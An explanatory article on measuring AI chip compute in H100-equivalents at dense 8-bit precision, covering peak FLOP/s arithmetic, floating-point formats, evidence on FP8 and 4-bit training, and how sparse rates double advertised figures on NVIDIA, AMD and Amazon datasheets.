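# Measuring AI chip compute at 8-bit precision in H100-equivalents

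## What does a chip's peak FLOP/s figure measure?

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once. Makers rate these chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. The peak figure is the highest rate the chip's design allows. For the H100 SXM, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA announced in 2022, the peak is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

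Companies and countries own chips of many makes and ages, so the number of chips they own is a poor guide to their computing capacity. Analysts often convert the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit peak by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. "Dense" means that the chip processes every number in its input, including zeros. The research institute Epoch AI used this method in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* to add up sales of chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in one quarter.

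Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference means using the trained network to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers.

### Counting operations

Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. To get one output, the chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 and weights 4, 5 and 6, it starts from zero and adds 1 × 4 to get 4, then 2 × 5 to get 14, then 3 × 6 to get 32. Each step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, is called a multiply-accumulate.

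A layer can have thousands of outputs, each with its own column of weights. Together the columns form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. Chips usually process many input lists at once, so the inputs form a matrix too. Multiplying a matrix of *m* rows and *k* columns by one of *k* rows and *n* columns gives *m* × *n* outputs, and each output takes *k* multiply-accumulates. With all three dimensions at 4,096, an ordinary size in a language model, the multiplication takes 68.7 billion multiply-accumulates.

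Datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the same job comes to 137 billion operations. Qualcomm (2024) gives the example of a unit that does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and so executes two operations per cycle. Texas Instruments (2023) rates the 8-bit matrix unit in one of its vision processors the same way, multiplying 1,024 multiply-accumulates per cycle by two and by a billion cycles per second to get about 2 trillion operations per second. The formula for a chip's performance in US export law also contains a factor of two, which the Bureau of Industry and Security attributes to "industry convention" in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

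It is easy to miss that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The 312 trillion operations per second listed for the A100, the H100's predecessor, consist of 156 trillion multiplications and 156 trillion additions, but a user in *A100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, asked whether they were really 312 trillion multiply-accumulates. Operations on whole numbers are counted the same way, but because they aren't floating-point, datasheets give their rate in OP/s, or in TOPS for trillions of operations per second.

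### Number formats

A peak figure also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. A floating-point format works like scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, several hold an exponent, and the rest hold the significant digits, or mantissa. Extra exponent bits widen the range of values the format can represent, and extra mantissa bits raise its precision by narrowing the gaps between neighbouring values.

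| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| FP8, E5M2 variant | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8, E4M3 variant | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | none | 127 |

BF16 stores π (3.14159 to five decimal places) as 3.140625, because its values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart. The E4M3 variant of FP8 stores it as 3.25, because its values in that range are 1/4 apart. FP4 has no values between 3 and 4, so it stores π as 3.

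The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. BF16 has the same range as FP32 and can hold 100,000, but only roughly, as 99,840. FP16 is more precise but cannot hold a number that large. FP8 involves a similar choice, and the H100 supports both variants. NVIDIA (2022) describes E4M3 as suited to computations that need more precision and less range, and E5M2 as suited to those that need more range and less precision. INT8 has no exponent. It consists of the 256 whole numbers from −128 to 127, which software multiplies by a scale factor to represent fractions or larger values.

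The number format given with a peak figure, such as FP8, is the format of the numbers being multiplied. The running total of their products usually has more bits, because rounding it to eight bits after every addition would soon make the result too inaccurate to use. The H100's matrix units, for example, multiply FP8 numbers but add the products in FP16 or FP32.

Shorter formats are faster largely because their multiplier circuits are smaller, so more fit on a chip. Each number also takes less memory and less time to move. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 AI chips, matrix units were on average about 8 times as fast in FP16, and about 13 times as fast in INT8, as the same chip's ordinary FP32 arithmetic. For the H100, the ratios were about 15 and 30. Halving the bit length from 32 to 16 can't account for gaps that large. Much of the gain comes from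 the matrix units, and NVIDIA also optimised the chip for shorter formats. A FLOP/s figure therefore means little without its number format, as the H100's figures range from 67 trillion in ordinary FP32 to 1,979 trillion in FP8.

### The H100's peak, step by step

*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern AI GPU as a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, with fast memory attached. NVIDIA calls each core a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Each SM in the H100 has general-purpose arithmetic units, for jobs such as adding two lists of numbers, and four matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. The Tensor Cores supply nearly all of the chip's peak FLOP/s.

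The peak is the number of matrix units, times the operations each one does per clock cycle, times the number of clock cycles per second. A technical note titled *peak flops* works this out for the H100 SXM in BF16:

- 132 SMs × 4 Tensor Cores = 528 Tensor Cores
- 512 multiply-accumulates × 2 = 1,024 operations per Tensor Core per cycle
- 528 × 1,024 = 540,672 operations per cycle for the whole chip
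- 540,672 × 1.83 billion cycles per second = 989.4 trillion operations per second

Each Tensor Core does twice as many operations per cycle in FP8 as in BF16, so the chip's peak rises to 1,979 trillion operations per second. At these peak rates, the 4,096-wide matrix multiplication from earlier would take 139 microseconds in BF16 and 69 in FP8.

NVIDIA's descriptions of the architecture directly support most of these inputs. They include the 132 SMs and the 528 Tensor Cores, and the 512 follows from two statements. NVIDIA (2020) put the A100's Tensor Core at 256 FP16 multiply-accumulates per cycle, with four Tensor Cores per SM. Two years later, the company said that an H100 SM does twice as much per cycle as an A100 SM on the same data type. The H100 also has four Tensor Cores per SM, so each must do 512.

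The clock rate is harder to confirm. An early NVIDIA white paper on the H100 lists it as "Not Finalized" and gives preliminary peaks of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s for BF16 and 2,000 trillion for FP8. Working backwards from the final specification gives 1.83 GHz, but that shows only that the numbers are consistent with each other. The A100 is a better test of the method because NVIDIA has published every input. The white paper lists the A100's 432 Tensor Cores and 1.41 GHz clock, and the 256 multiply-accumulates in the 2020 description count as 512 operations per core per cycle. Multiplying the three numbers gives 312 trillion FLOP/s, the peak that NVIDIA advertises.

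NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8. These are sparse rates, which also count operations the chip skips because some values are zero, and they are twice the dense rates. A figure of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s could therefore be either the sparse BF16 rate or the dense FP8 rate.

Peak FLOP/s also depends on the version of the chip. The H100 in "H100-equivalent" is the SXM version, which draws up to 700 watts. The H100 NVL, which fits ordinary server slots and draws at most 400 watts, has a sparse FP8 rate of 3,341 trillion FLOP/s, so its dense peak is about 16% lower than the SXM's.

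### What the peak leaves out

A chip's peak FLOP/s is an upper bound, calculated by multiplying design figures. It assumes that every matrix unit starts a new batch of work on every cycle and that the clock stays at the speed used in the calculation. Epoch AI calls peak performance a "useful upper bound" and a standard basis for comparing chips, but notes that real workloads typically use only a fraction of it, called the workload's utilisation.

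The first weak assumption is that the chip runs at its maximum clock speed. Processors slow down when they approach their power or temperature limits, which is why *peak flops* calls the calculation "a bit contrived". Arithmetic throughput falls in proportion to the clock. When the site Chips and Cheese tested the PCIe version of the H100, which has a 350-watt limit, the chip's clock fell at times to 1,395 MHz, just under 80% of the maximum. The cause was apparently the power limit, since the chip stayed cool. In the same tests, the A100 reached its maximum of 1,410 MHz and stayed there.

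Makers also have some freedom in choosing which clock speed to assume. For AI figures, NVIDIA used the A100's boost clock, the highest it offers. For HPL, the benchmark behind the best-known ranking of supercomputers, the submitter chooses. *peak flops* reports that NVIDIA used to assume 1,305 MHz for the A100, a speed the chip could sustain within its power limit, while the supercomputer maker HPE/Cray assumed the base clock of 1,095 MHz. In the 64-bit arithmetic that HPL uses, the chip's peak at these three speeds is 19.5, 18.0 and 15.1 trillion operations per second, respectively. Assuming a lower peak makes the machine look more efficient, because the measured result is closer to that peak.

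How much of a chip's peak FLOP/s a program can reach depends on which instructions it uses. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, tested the H800 PCIe, a variant of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. With the newest matrix instructions, the chip ran at over 95% of its peak, though the matrices contained only zeros, which take little power to multiply. With an older type of instruction it averaged 62.9%, so a program written for earlier chips may leave more than a third of the peak unused. FP8 delivered nearly double the performance of FP16 in the same tests, which supports the ratio between their peak figures.

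The peak calculation does not include memory capacity, the amount of data a chip's main memory can hold, or memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from that memory. The H100 SXM has a memory capacity of 80 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Memory still affects the speed a chip achieves, because the matrix units cannot start a calculation until their inputs arrive.

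How much this matters depends on how often the chip can reuse the data it has read. In the 4,096-wide example, each BF16 matrix takes up 34 million bytes. Reading the two inputs and writing the result takes about 30 microseconds, well below the 139 microseconds of arithmetic, so a well-written program can overlap the memory traffic with the computation. If the input is a single row of 4,096 numbers instead of 4,096 rows, the arithmetic shrinks to 0.03 microseconds, but the chip still has to read the whole matrix of weights, which takes 10 microseconds. The chip spends over 99% of the time waiting for memory, and one with double the peak FLOP/s and the same bandwidth would be hardly any faster.

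Many models do not fit on one chip. A model with 70 billion weights in BF16 needs 140 gigabytes for the weights alone, so it takes at least two H100s, which have to exchange intermediate results. The H100 SXM's direct links to other GPUs carry 900 gigabytes per second, about a quarter of its memory bandwidth, and connections between distant servers are slower. A chip's peak FLOP/s figure does not account for the speed of these connections.

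These omissions have grown more important over time. Among the chips released between 2010 and 2023 that Epoch AI studied, peak FP32 performance doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only about every 4 years, so each new generation had less bandwidth relative to its peak performance. On November 9, 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference hardware that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

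## Why are AI chips compared at 8-bit precision?

Converting chips into H100-equivalents requires choosing a number format, and Epoch AI has changed its choice. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) compared chips by their 16-bit rates to estimate the computing capacity of large technology companies. Epoch AI's newer database, *AI Chip Sales*, uses dense 8-bit rates, or 16-bit rates for chips that lack 8-bit hardware. Epoch AI's stated reason is its understanding that developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and that major AI labs also train in them.

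Epoch AI expects the choice of precision to make little difference in most cases, because halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's peak performance, regardless of manufacturer. The choice mattered even less for the 2024 estimates, because Epoch AI simplified them by treating every NVIDIA chip sold from 2023 onwards as an H100, which counts as one H100-equivalent in any format.

### Why fewer bits run faster

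To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit adds their exponents and multiplies their significant digits. As in long multiplication, it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Counting the leading 1 that neither format stores, BF16 has eight significant binary digits and the E4M3 variant of FP8 has four. A multiplication therefore takes 64 one-digit products in BF16 and 16 in E4M3.

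Going from BF16 to FP8 shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size but only doubles peak throughput, because the adders that keep the running totals stay wide and the multipliers can't work faster than their inputs arrive. One matrix instruction on the H100 takes in 32 bytes along each row, which is 16 values in BF16 or 32 in FP8. The chip therefore does twice as many multiplications in FP8 while moving the same number of bytes per cycle.

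Shorter numbers also help when memory is the bottleneck. An H100 takes 10 microseconds to read a 4,096-wide matrix of weights in BF16 and 5 in FP8. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 70, which just fits into one H100's memory. Inference benefits from shorter numbers even when the matrix units are mostly idle.

### E4M3, E5M2 and scaling factors

Engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed the two FP8 layouts together in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022). E5M2 follows the usual conventions for floating-point numbers and is effectively FP16 with eight mantissa bits cut off. E4M3 departs from those conventions to gain range. It has no code for infinity and only one mantissa pattern for "not a number", the result of an invalid operation. The freed codes raise its largest value from 240 to 448.

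Even so, E4M3 covers a much narrower range of values than E5M2. Its largest value is about 230,000 times its smallest positive value, which is about 0.002. For E5M2, which goes down to 0.000015, the ratio is 3.8 billion.

This difference suits the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the network turns its input into a prediction, and each layer passes its outputs, called activations, to the next. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the prediction's error. Gradients vary far more in size than weights and activations do. Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients.

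Neither layout has enough range to store a network's numbers unscaled. Suppose the largest gradient in a matrix is 0.0007. E4M3 would round it, and every other gradient in the matrix, to zero. Software avoids this by first multiplying the whole matrix by a scaling factor, here 640,000, which turns the largest gradient into 448. A gradient of 0.0000035 becomes 2.24, which E4M3 stores as 2.25. After the matrix multiplication, the software divides each output by the factor, which adds little work compared with the thousands of multiply-accumulates needed to compute that output.

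A single unusually large value can make the stored small values less accurate. If the same matrix contained a gradient of 0.7, the scaling factor would have to drop to 640. The gradient of 0.0000035 would then become 0.00224, and E4M3 would store it as 0.00195, which is 13% too small.

Developers have several ways to set the scaling factors. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8*, an introduction to training in the format, describes "delayed scaling", which bases the factor on the largest values in previous training steps. A brief spike can keep affecting the factor after it has passed and cause the training run to fail. Computing the factor from the current values avoids this problem. Block scaling gives each small group of numbers its own factor, so an outlier affects only its own group. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, do this in hardware for a format called MXFP8, in which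 every 32 consecutive values share one factor.

### How FP8 differs from INT8

INT8 also relies on scaling factors, but its values are evenly spaced, while FP8 values are closer together near zero. If a scaling factor maps the largest number in a matrix to INT8's maximum of 127, a number a thousandth as large becomes 0.127 and rounds to zero. E4M3 would store the same number with an error of about 2%. INT8 is more precise near the top of the range, where its steps are 0.8% of the largest value, compared with 7% for E4M3.

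Micikevicius and colleagues compared the two on language models that were trained at 16-bit precision and then converted for inference. They tested BERT, an older model, on answering questions about a text. They scored the others, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word.

| Model | Measure | 16-bit | INT8 | FP8 (E4M3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
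| BERT Base | F1 score, higher is better | 88.19 | 76.89 | 88.09 |
| BERT Large | F1 score, higher is better | 90.87 | 89.65 | 90.94 |
| GPT-3, 126 million weights | perplexity, lower is better | 19.01 | 28.37 | 19.43 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion weights | perplexity, lower is better | 10.19 | 12.74 | 10.29 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | perplexity, lower is better | 8.51 | 10.29 | 8.41 |

FP8 stayed close to the 16-bit results, while INT8 lost accuracy on all five models. Both conversions used standard scaling, so more careful methods might narrow the gap. The gap is wider in training because, as NVIDIA points out, gradients can take extreme values that INT8's fixed spacing handles badly.

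Epoch AI's definition allows either 8-bit format, so it counts a chip whose only 8-bit format is INT8 at its full 8-bit rate. That is reasonable for inference, but for training, such a chip would probably have to use 16-bit arithmetic, at about half the speed.

### How common is 8-bit arithmetic?

Several developers have published evidence of 8-bit inference. The translation company DeepL, which runs a cluster of 544 H100s, found that for most batch sizes, FP8 let it process twice as much text as BF16 with the same delay for the user. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, distributes its V4 models in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit formats. NVIDIA offers 8-bit and 4-bit versions of its 120-billion-weight model, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). These examples fit the first half of Epoch AI's reason, but they are not a survey.

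The second half, about training, is harder to check. The broadest evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Epoch AI used a language model to search technical reports and published code for the numeric format used to train 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. It found the format for 272 of them, about a third. When researchers checked 194 cases by hand, the automated answer was wrong in eight.

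FP16 and BF16 each gained their first users within two years, reached half of new models around the third year and became the default within five. In May 2025, BF16 was late in its adoption cycle and FP8 was just emerging. If FP8 follows the same path, it could be the standard by around 2028. This projection is based on two earlier formats, whose adoption depended on when suitable hardware arrived.

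The missing data on two thirds of the models matters more than the mistakes. Developers of the best-known recent models tend to publish the least about training, so Epoch AI could not determine the format for many of these models. The first models to use a new format have also tended to be among the most compute-intensive of their year, often in the top tenth. FP8's share of computing could therefore be well above its share of models. That would make the study consistent with the statement that major labs train in 8 bits, but the statement remains an informed guess for labs that disclose nothing.

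Some large models have a documented training format. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, the first successful use of FP8 training at industrial scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) refers to DeepSeek's "existing FP8 training framework", and the model card lists the V4 base models as mostly FP8. The Italian company iGenius used FP8 for further training of a model with 355 billion weights, keeping BF16 for sensitive layers. NVIDIA used its 4-bit format, NVFP4, to train a model with 550 billion weights, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

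| Model | Year | Weights | Training text, in tokens | Main format in initial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | FP8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | FP8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 120 billion | 25 trillion | NVFP4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 |

The table overrepresents companies that train in newer formats, because a developer that trains in BF16 has little reason to announce it. The claim that BF16 is the default is therefore based on Epoch AI's aggregate data. The format a model is published in can also differ from the one used for most of its training. For example, NVIDIA released the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra in BF16 but did most of its training arithmetic in 4 bits.

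### How DeepSeek trained a model in FP8

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of each layer are split into many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the H100 variant for the Chinese market. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) list two ways the H800 falls short of the H100: slower 64-bit arithmetic and slower links between GPUs. Neither affects 8-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek's experience with FP8 carries over to the H100.

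Each weight matrix requires three matrix multiplications per training step. One produces the layer's outputs, and two in the backward pass produce the gradients for its inputs and weights. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), all three ran in FP8. These multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in training.

DeepSeek kept the rest in BF16 or FP32, including the attention calculation, normalisation, the component that chooses the experts, and the first and last parts of the network, which convert tokens into numbers and back. It also kept a master copy of the weights in FP32, because a training step changes a weight only slightly. E4M3 values just above 1 are 1/8 apart, so adding 0.0001 to an FP8 weight of 1 would leave it at 1, however many times the program repeated the step. The program therefore updates the FP32 copy and makes a fresh FP8 version for the multiplications.

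DeepSeek used block scaling, with one scaling factor for every 128 activations in a row and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. With such small groups, E4M3 had enough range for gradients too, so DeepSeek did not need E5M2. The size and shape of the groups mattered. Training a test model with about 16 billion weights failed when DeepSeek used 128 × 128 blocks for gradients as well.

The H100 family nominally adds up FP8 products in FP32, but DeepSeek found that the Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits of precision. According to Zhao and colleagues, the Tensor Core takes 32 products at a time, shifts them to line up with the largest and cuts off everything beyond 13 binary places. The running total goes into a register with the same 13 places. Once that total reaches 1,024, it can only move in steps of 1/8, so adding 0.1 has no effect. In FP32 the step would be about 0.0001. In DeepSeek's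 test with 4,096 products per output, the error reached nearly 2%.

To limit the loss of accuracy, DeepSeek's program moves the partial total out of the Tensor Cores after every 128 products, or four matrix instructions. The chip's general-purpose arithmetic units then apply the scaling factors and add the result to a true FP32 total. This restores the accuracy, but moving the data back and forth takes extra time. Zhao and colleagues asked chipmakers for more precise totals and for Tensor Cores that apply the scaling factors themselves, and noted that Blackwell's Tensor Cores already apply them.

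To measure how FP8 affects quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion weights, in both FP8 and BF16. The FP8 loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. DeepSeek did not run this comparison on DeepSeek-V3 itself because training the full model twice would have been too expensive.

### The case for staying at 16 bits

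BF16 is much easier to use than FP8 because its range is wide enough that it needs no scaling factors or special handling of outliers. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that FP8 schemes before DeepSeek's were never economically viable. It takes DeepSeek's custom code as confirmation, reasoning that DeepSeek would not have had to write its own if the earlier schemes had been stable and cheap enough. The paper also calls for rigorous tests of whether newer schemes match BF16, since developers may have tuned them to familiar models and settings.

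In early tests of FP8, Micikevicius and colleagues trained language models with up to 175 billion weights and found almost no difference between FP8 and 16-bit training. At 22 billion weights, for example, perplexity was 7.24 in FP8 and 7.21 in 16 bits. But they simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs to FP8 values and then doing the arithmetic in a 16-bit format. This tested the number format, but it could not have revealed the imprecise accumulation that DeepSeek later found in the hardware.

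Tests on real chips have since supported FP8, though with smaller speed gains than the peak figures suggest. DeepL used NVIDIA's standard software to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens in both FP8 and BF16. The BF16 version had a slightly lower loss, but the gap was much smaller than the normal step-to-step fluctuation, and a test on English and German text showed no drop in quality.

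DeepL's training ran 50% faster in FP8, although the H100's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak. Some of the work stays in higher precision and doesn't speed up. If the FP8 parts ran exactly twice as fast, they took up two thirds of the original training time. A developer who stays with BF16 gives up perhaps a third of the possible speed but avoids a good deal of engineering and some risk that an expensive run will fail. That can be a sensible choice for a small team, but it is harder to justify for a company that trains on tens of thousands of chips and can reuse the engineering, as DeepSeek did for V4.

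### The case for moving to 4 bits

Blackwell chips also have hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, which could increase speed further. Because 4 bits can represent so few values, 4-bit training depends even more on scaling and rounding. The NVFP4 format gives each small block of values its own scaling factor, stored in FP8, and adds a second factor for the whole matrix.

NVIDIA's training method also applies a transformation that mixes the values in a group so that no single outlier dominates. It then uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. FP4 has no values between 3 and 4, so 3.25 becomes 4 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise, and the average is still 3.25. Ordinary rounding would always give 3, and the errors would add up over many steps.

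*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compared NVFP4, a 4-bit format, with FP8 by training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in each format. The losses stayed close, but a small gap opened late in training, and the 4-bit model did slightly worse on coding tasks. Switching to higher precision for the final stage of training brought its loss closer to that of the FP8 model.

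Nemotron 3 Ultra is a far larger test of 4-bit training. NVIDIA kept the last 16 of its 108 layers, the attention projections and several other components in higher precision. To estimate how much 4-bit arithmetic raised the loss, the company took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies.

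The result is strong evidence that 4-bit training works at scale, but it does not show how well training in BF16 from the start would have worked, because every copy began with weights from 4-bit training. The gap at the end of the third test was only 0.03%, but this is less impressive than it looks because both versions had become unstable by then. Switching to BF16 did not stop the instability, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

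It is less clear how far these results extend beyond NVIDIA, which designs both the chips and the format. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026) compares training methods on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs or other 4-bit formats.

Developers already release some models with 4-bit weights for inference. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) lists several, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But 4-bit storage does not always mean 4-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit activations. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current hardware multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers, although future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at it. The smaller weights save memory and bandwidth, but the chip's 8-bit peak still applies to the multiplication.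 DeepSeek counts the computation these models need in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs".

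## How does sparsity double the advertised figure?

H100-equivalents use dense rates, but chipmakers often advertise the sparse rate, which also counts operations the chip skips. On recent AMD chips and most of NVIDIA's recent ones, the sparse rate for 8-bit arithmetic is twice the dense rate. An analyst who divides another chip's sparse rate by the H100's dense rate will therefore get twice the correct figure. AMD's MI300X, for example, would come to 2.6 H100-equivalents instead of 1.3.

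### How 2:4 sparsity works

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero and have little effect on its outputs. Developers can set these weights to exactly zero, which is called pruning. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the running total, so a chip could save time by skipping the pruned weights. But matrix units work on regular blocks of numbers, so they can't easily skip zeros scattered at random.

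*Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre et al., 2021) describes NVIDIA's solution, which first appeared in the A100. At least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. Each group of four is then stored as two values, so the hardware can always locate the next group.

Take a row of eight weights, 5, 1, −1, 3, 1, −4, 2 and 0, and eight inputs, 2, 7, 4, 1, 3, 1, 5 and 6. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the products takes eight multiply-accumulates and gives 25. With 2:4 sparsity, the calculation has four steps:

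1. **Prune.** Software splits the row into two groups of four and sets the two smallest weights in each to zero, ignoring minus signs. The row becomes 5, 0, 0, 3, 0, −4, 2, 0.
2. **Compress.** Software stores only 5, 3, −4 and 2, along with each one's position in its group, counting from zero. The positions are 0 and 3 in the first group and 1 and 2 in the second. Each position takes two bits, so in an 8-bit format the row takes 40 bits instead of 64.
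3. **Select.** The Tensor Core reads the positions and picks out the matching inputs, which are 2 and 1 from the first group and 1 and 5 from the second.
4. **Multiply.** The Tensor Core computes 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 − 4 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 19, using four multiply-accumulates.

Pruning changed the answer from 25 to 19. Skipping the zeros doesn't change it any further, because the four skipped products would all have been zero. After pruning, Mishra and colleagues retrain the network, keeping the zeros in place, so that the remaining weights can make up for the lost ones.

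The hardware can at most double the speed. A group with three or four zeros still takes up two slots, so a matrix that is 90% zeros runs no faster than one that is 50% zeros. A group with only one zero does not fit the format. Zeros among the inputs save no time, because only one of the two matrices can be sparse. The program also has to supply that matrix in compressed form, so an unpruned network runs at the dense rate.

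### Why makers count the skipped operations

A Tensor Core multiplies at the same rate in sparse mode but finishes sooner because it has half as many multiplications to do. The 4,096-wide matrix multiplication from earlier takes 137 billion operations, which an H100 running at its dense FP8 peak completes in 69 microseconds. With 2:4 weights, the chip does 69 billion operations in 35 microseconds, which is still 1,979 trillion per second. NVIDIA counts all 137 billion operations, including the half the chip skipped, and dividing those by 35 microseconds gives the advertised 3,958 trillion per second. NVIDIA labelled these rates "effective" when it announced the H100.

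The dense rate is the better basis for adding up chips because it doesn't depend on whether their owners prune their models. There is some logic to the doubled figure, since a customer whose network fits the pattern gets its outputs in half the time, as if the chip had become twice as fast at the original job. But the pruned network is a different network. A developer could also halve the arithmetic by choosing a model with half as many weights, and nobody would add the missing operations to the chip's FLOP/s.

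### Reading the H100 datasheet

NVIDIA's July 2023 H100 datasheet lists the SXM version's FP8 rate as 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s), with the footnote "With sparsity." The dense rate is half that, 1,979 teraFLOPS.

| Format | Printed rate (trillions per second) | Footnote | Dense rate (trillions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | none | 67 |
| TF32 | 989 | with sparsity | 495 |
| BF16 and FP16 | 1,979 | with sparsity | 989 |
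| FP8 and INT8 | 3,958 | with sparsity | 1,979 |

TF32 is a format for matrix units that combines the range of FP32 with the precision of FP16. The ordinary FP32 rate has no footnote because sparsity does not apply to it, so halving the whole column would understate that rate.

The H100's sparse BF16 rate equals its dense FP8 rate because sparsity and halving the bit length each double the speed. An unlabeled figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second is therefore easy to misread. An analyst who takes it for the dense BF16 rate will think the H100 is twice as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as it is. Another, who knows that NVIDIA advertises sparse rates, might halve the figure when it is already the dense FP8 rate. Using the resulting 989 trillion as the 8-bit yardstick would double the H100-equivalents of all other chips.

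The same problem affects TF32, the next format up. NVIDIA writes on its H100 product page that programs can use TF32 to reach one petaflop, or 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, "with zero code changes". That figure is the sparse rate of 989 trillion, rounded up. Without pruning, a program can reach at most 495 trillion.

### Converting sparse rates to dense ones

Converting an advertised figure to a dense rate starts with checking the footnotes to see whether it is sparse. If it is, dividing it by the sparsity ratio, which is the sparse rate divided by the dense rate in the same format, gives the dense rate. If the maker also publishes the dense rate, using that directly is safer.

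When AMD compares its chips with NVIDIA's, it divides NVIDIA's published figures by two to get dense rates, according to a footnote in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC*. This gives 1,978.9 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 for the H200, which has the same peak rates as the H100. AMD's MI300X has a dense FP8 rate of 2,614.9 trillion FLOP/s and a sparse rate of 5,229.8 trillion. AMD's product brief for the chip leads with the sparse figure but labels it as sparse. The older MI250X has no sparsity hardware, so its INT8 rate of 383 trillion OP/s is already dense.

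For the newer MI355X, AMD lists 5 petaFLOP/s (5,000 trillion FLOP/s) of dense FP8 and 10.1 with sparsity. The chip's dense 4-bit rate is also 10.1, so that figure could be either rate and is as ambiguous as the H100's 1,979. An AMD brochure also lists a sparse 4-bit rate of 20.1, four times the dense 8-bit rate.

Amazon's Trainium2 has a sparse rate four times its dense rate, rather than twice. *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists "4x sparsity (16:4)", which presumably means that at most four of every 16 values are non-zero. An AWS blog post gives the chip's FP8 rate as 1.3 petaFLOP/s dense and 5.2 petaFLOP/s sparse. Halving the sparse rate would give 2.6 petaFLOP/s, twice the true dense rate.

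AWS's technical documentation is harder to reconcile with that post. It rates each of the chip's eight cores at 158 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, 79 trillion in 16-bit formats and up to 316 trillion with sparsity. The whole chip's total is then 1.3 petaFLOP/s of dense FP8, as in the post, but only 2.5 petaFLOP/s with sparsity. The sparse figure is probably a 16-bit rate, since 316 is four times 79. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* supports this reading, listing 164 petaFLOP/s of sparse 16-bit compute for a server with 64 of the chips, or about 2.6 per chip. The dense 8-bit rate is the same whether or not this reading is correct.

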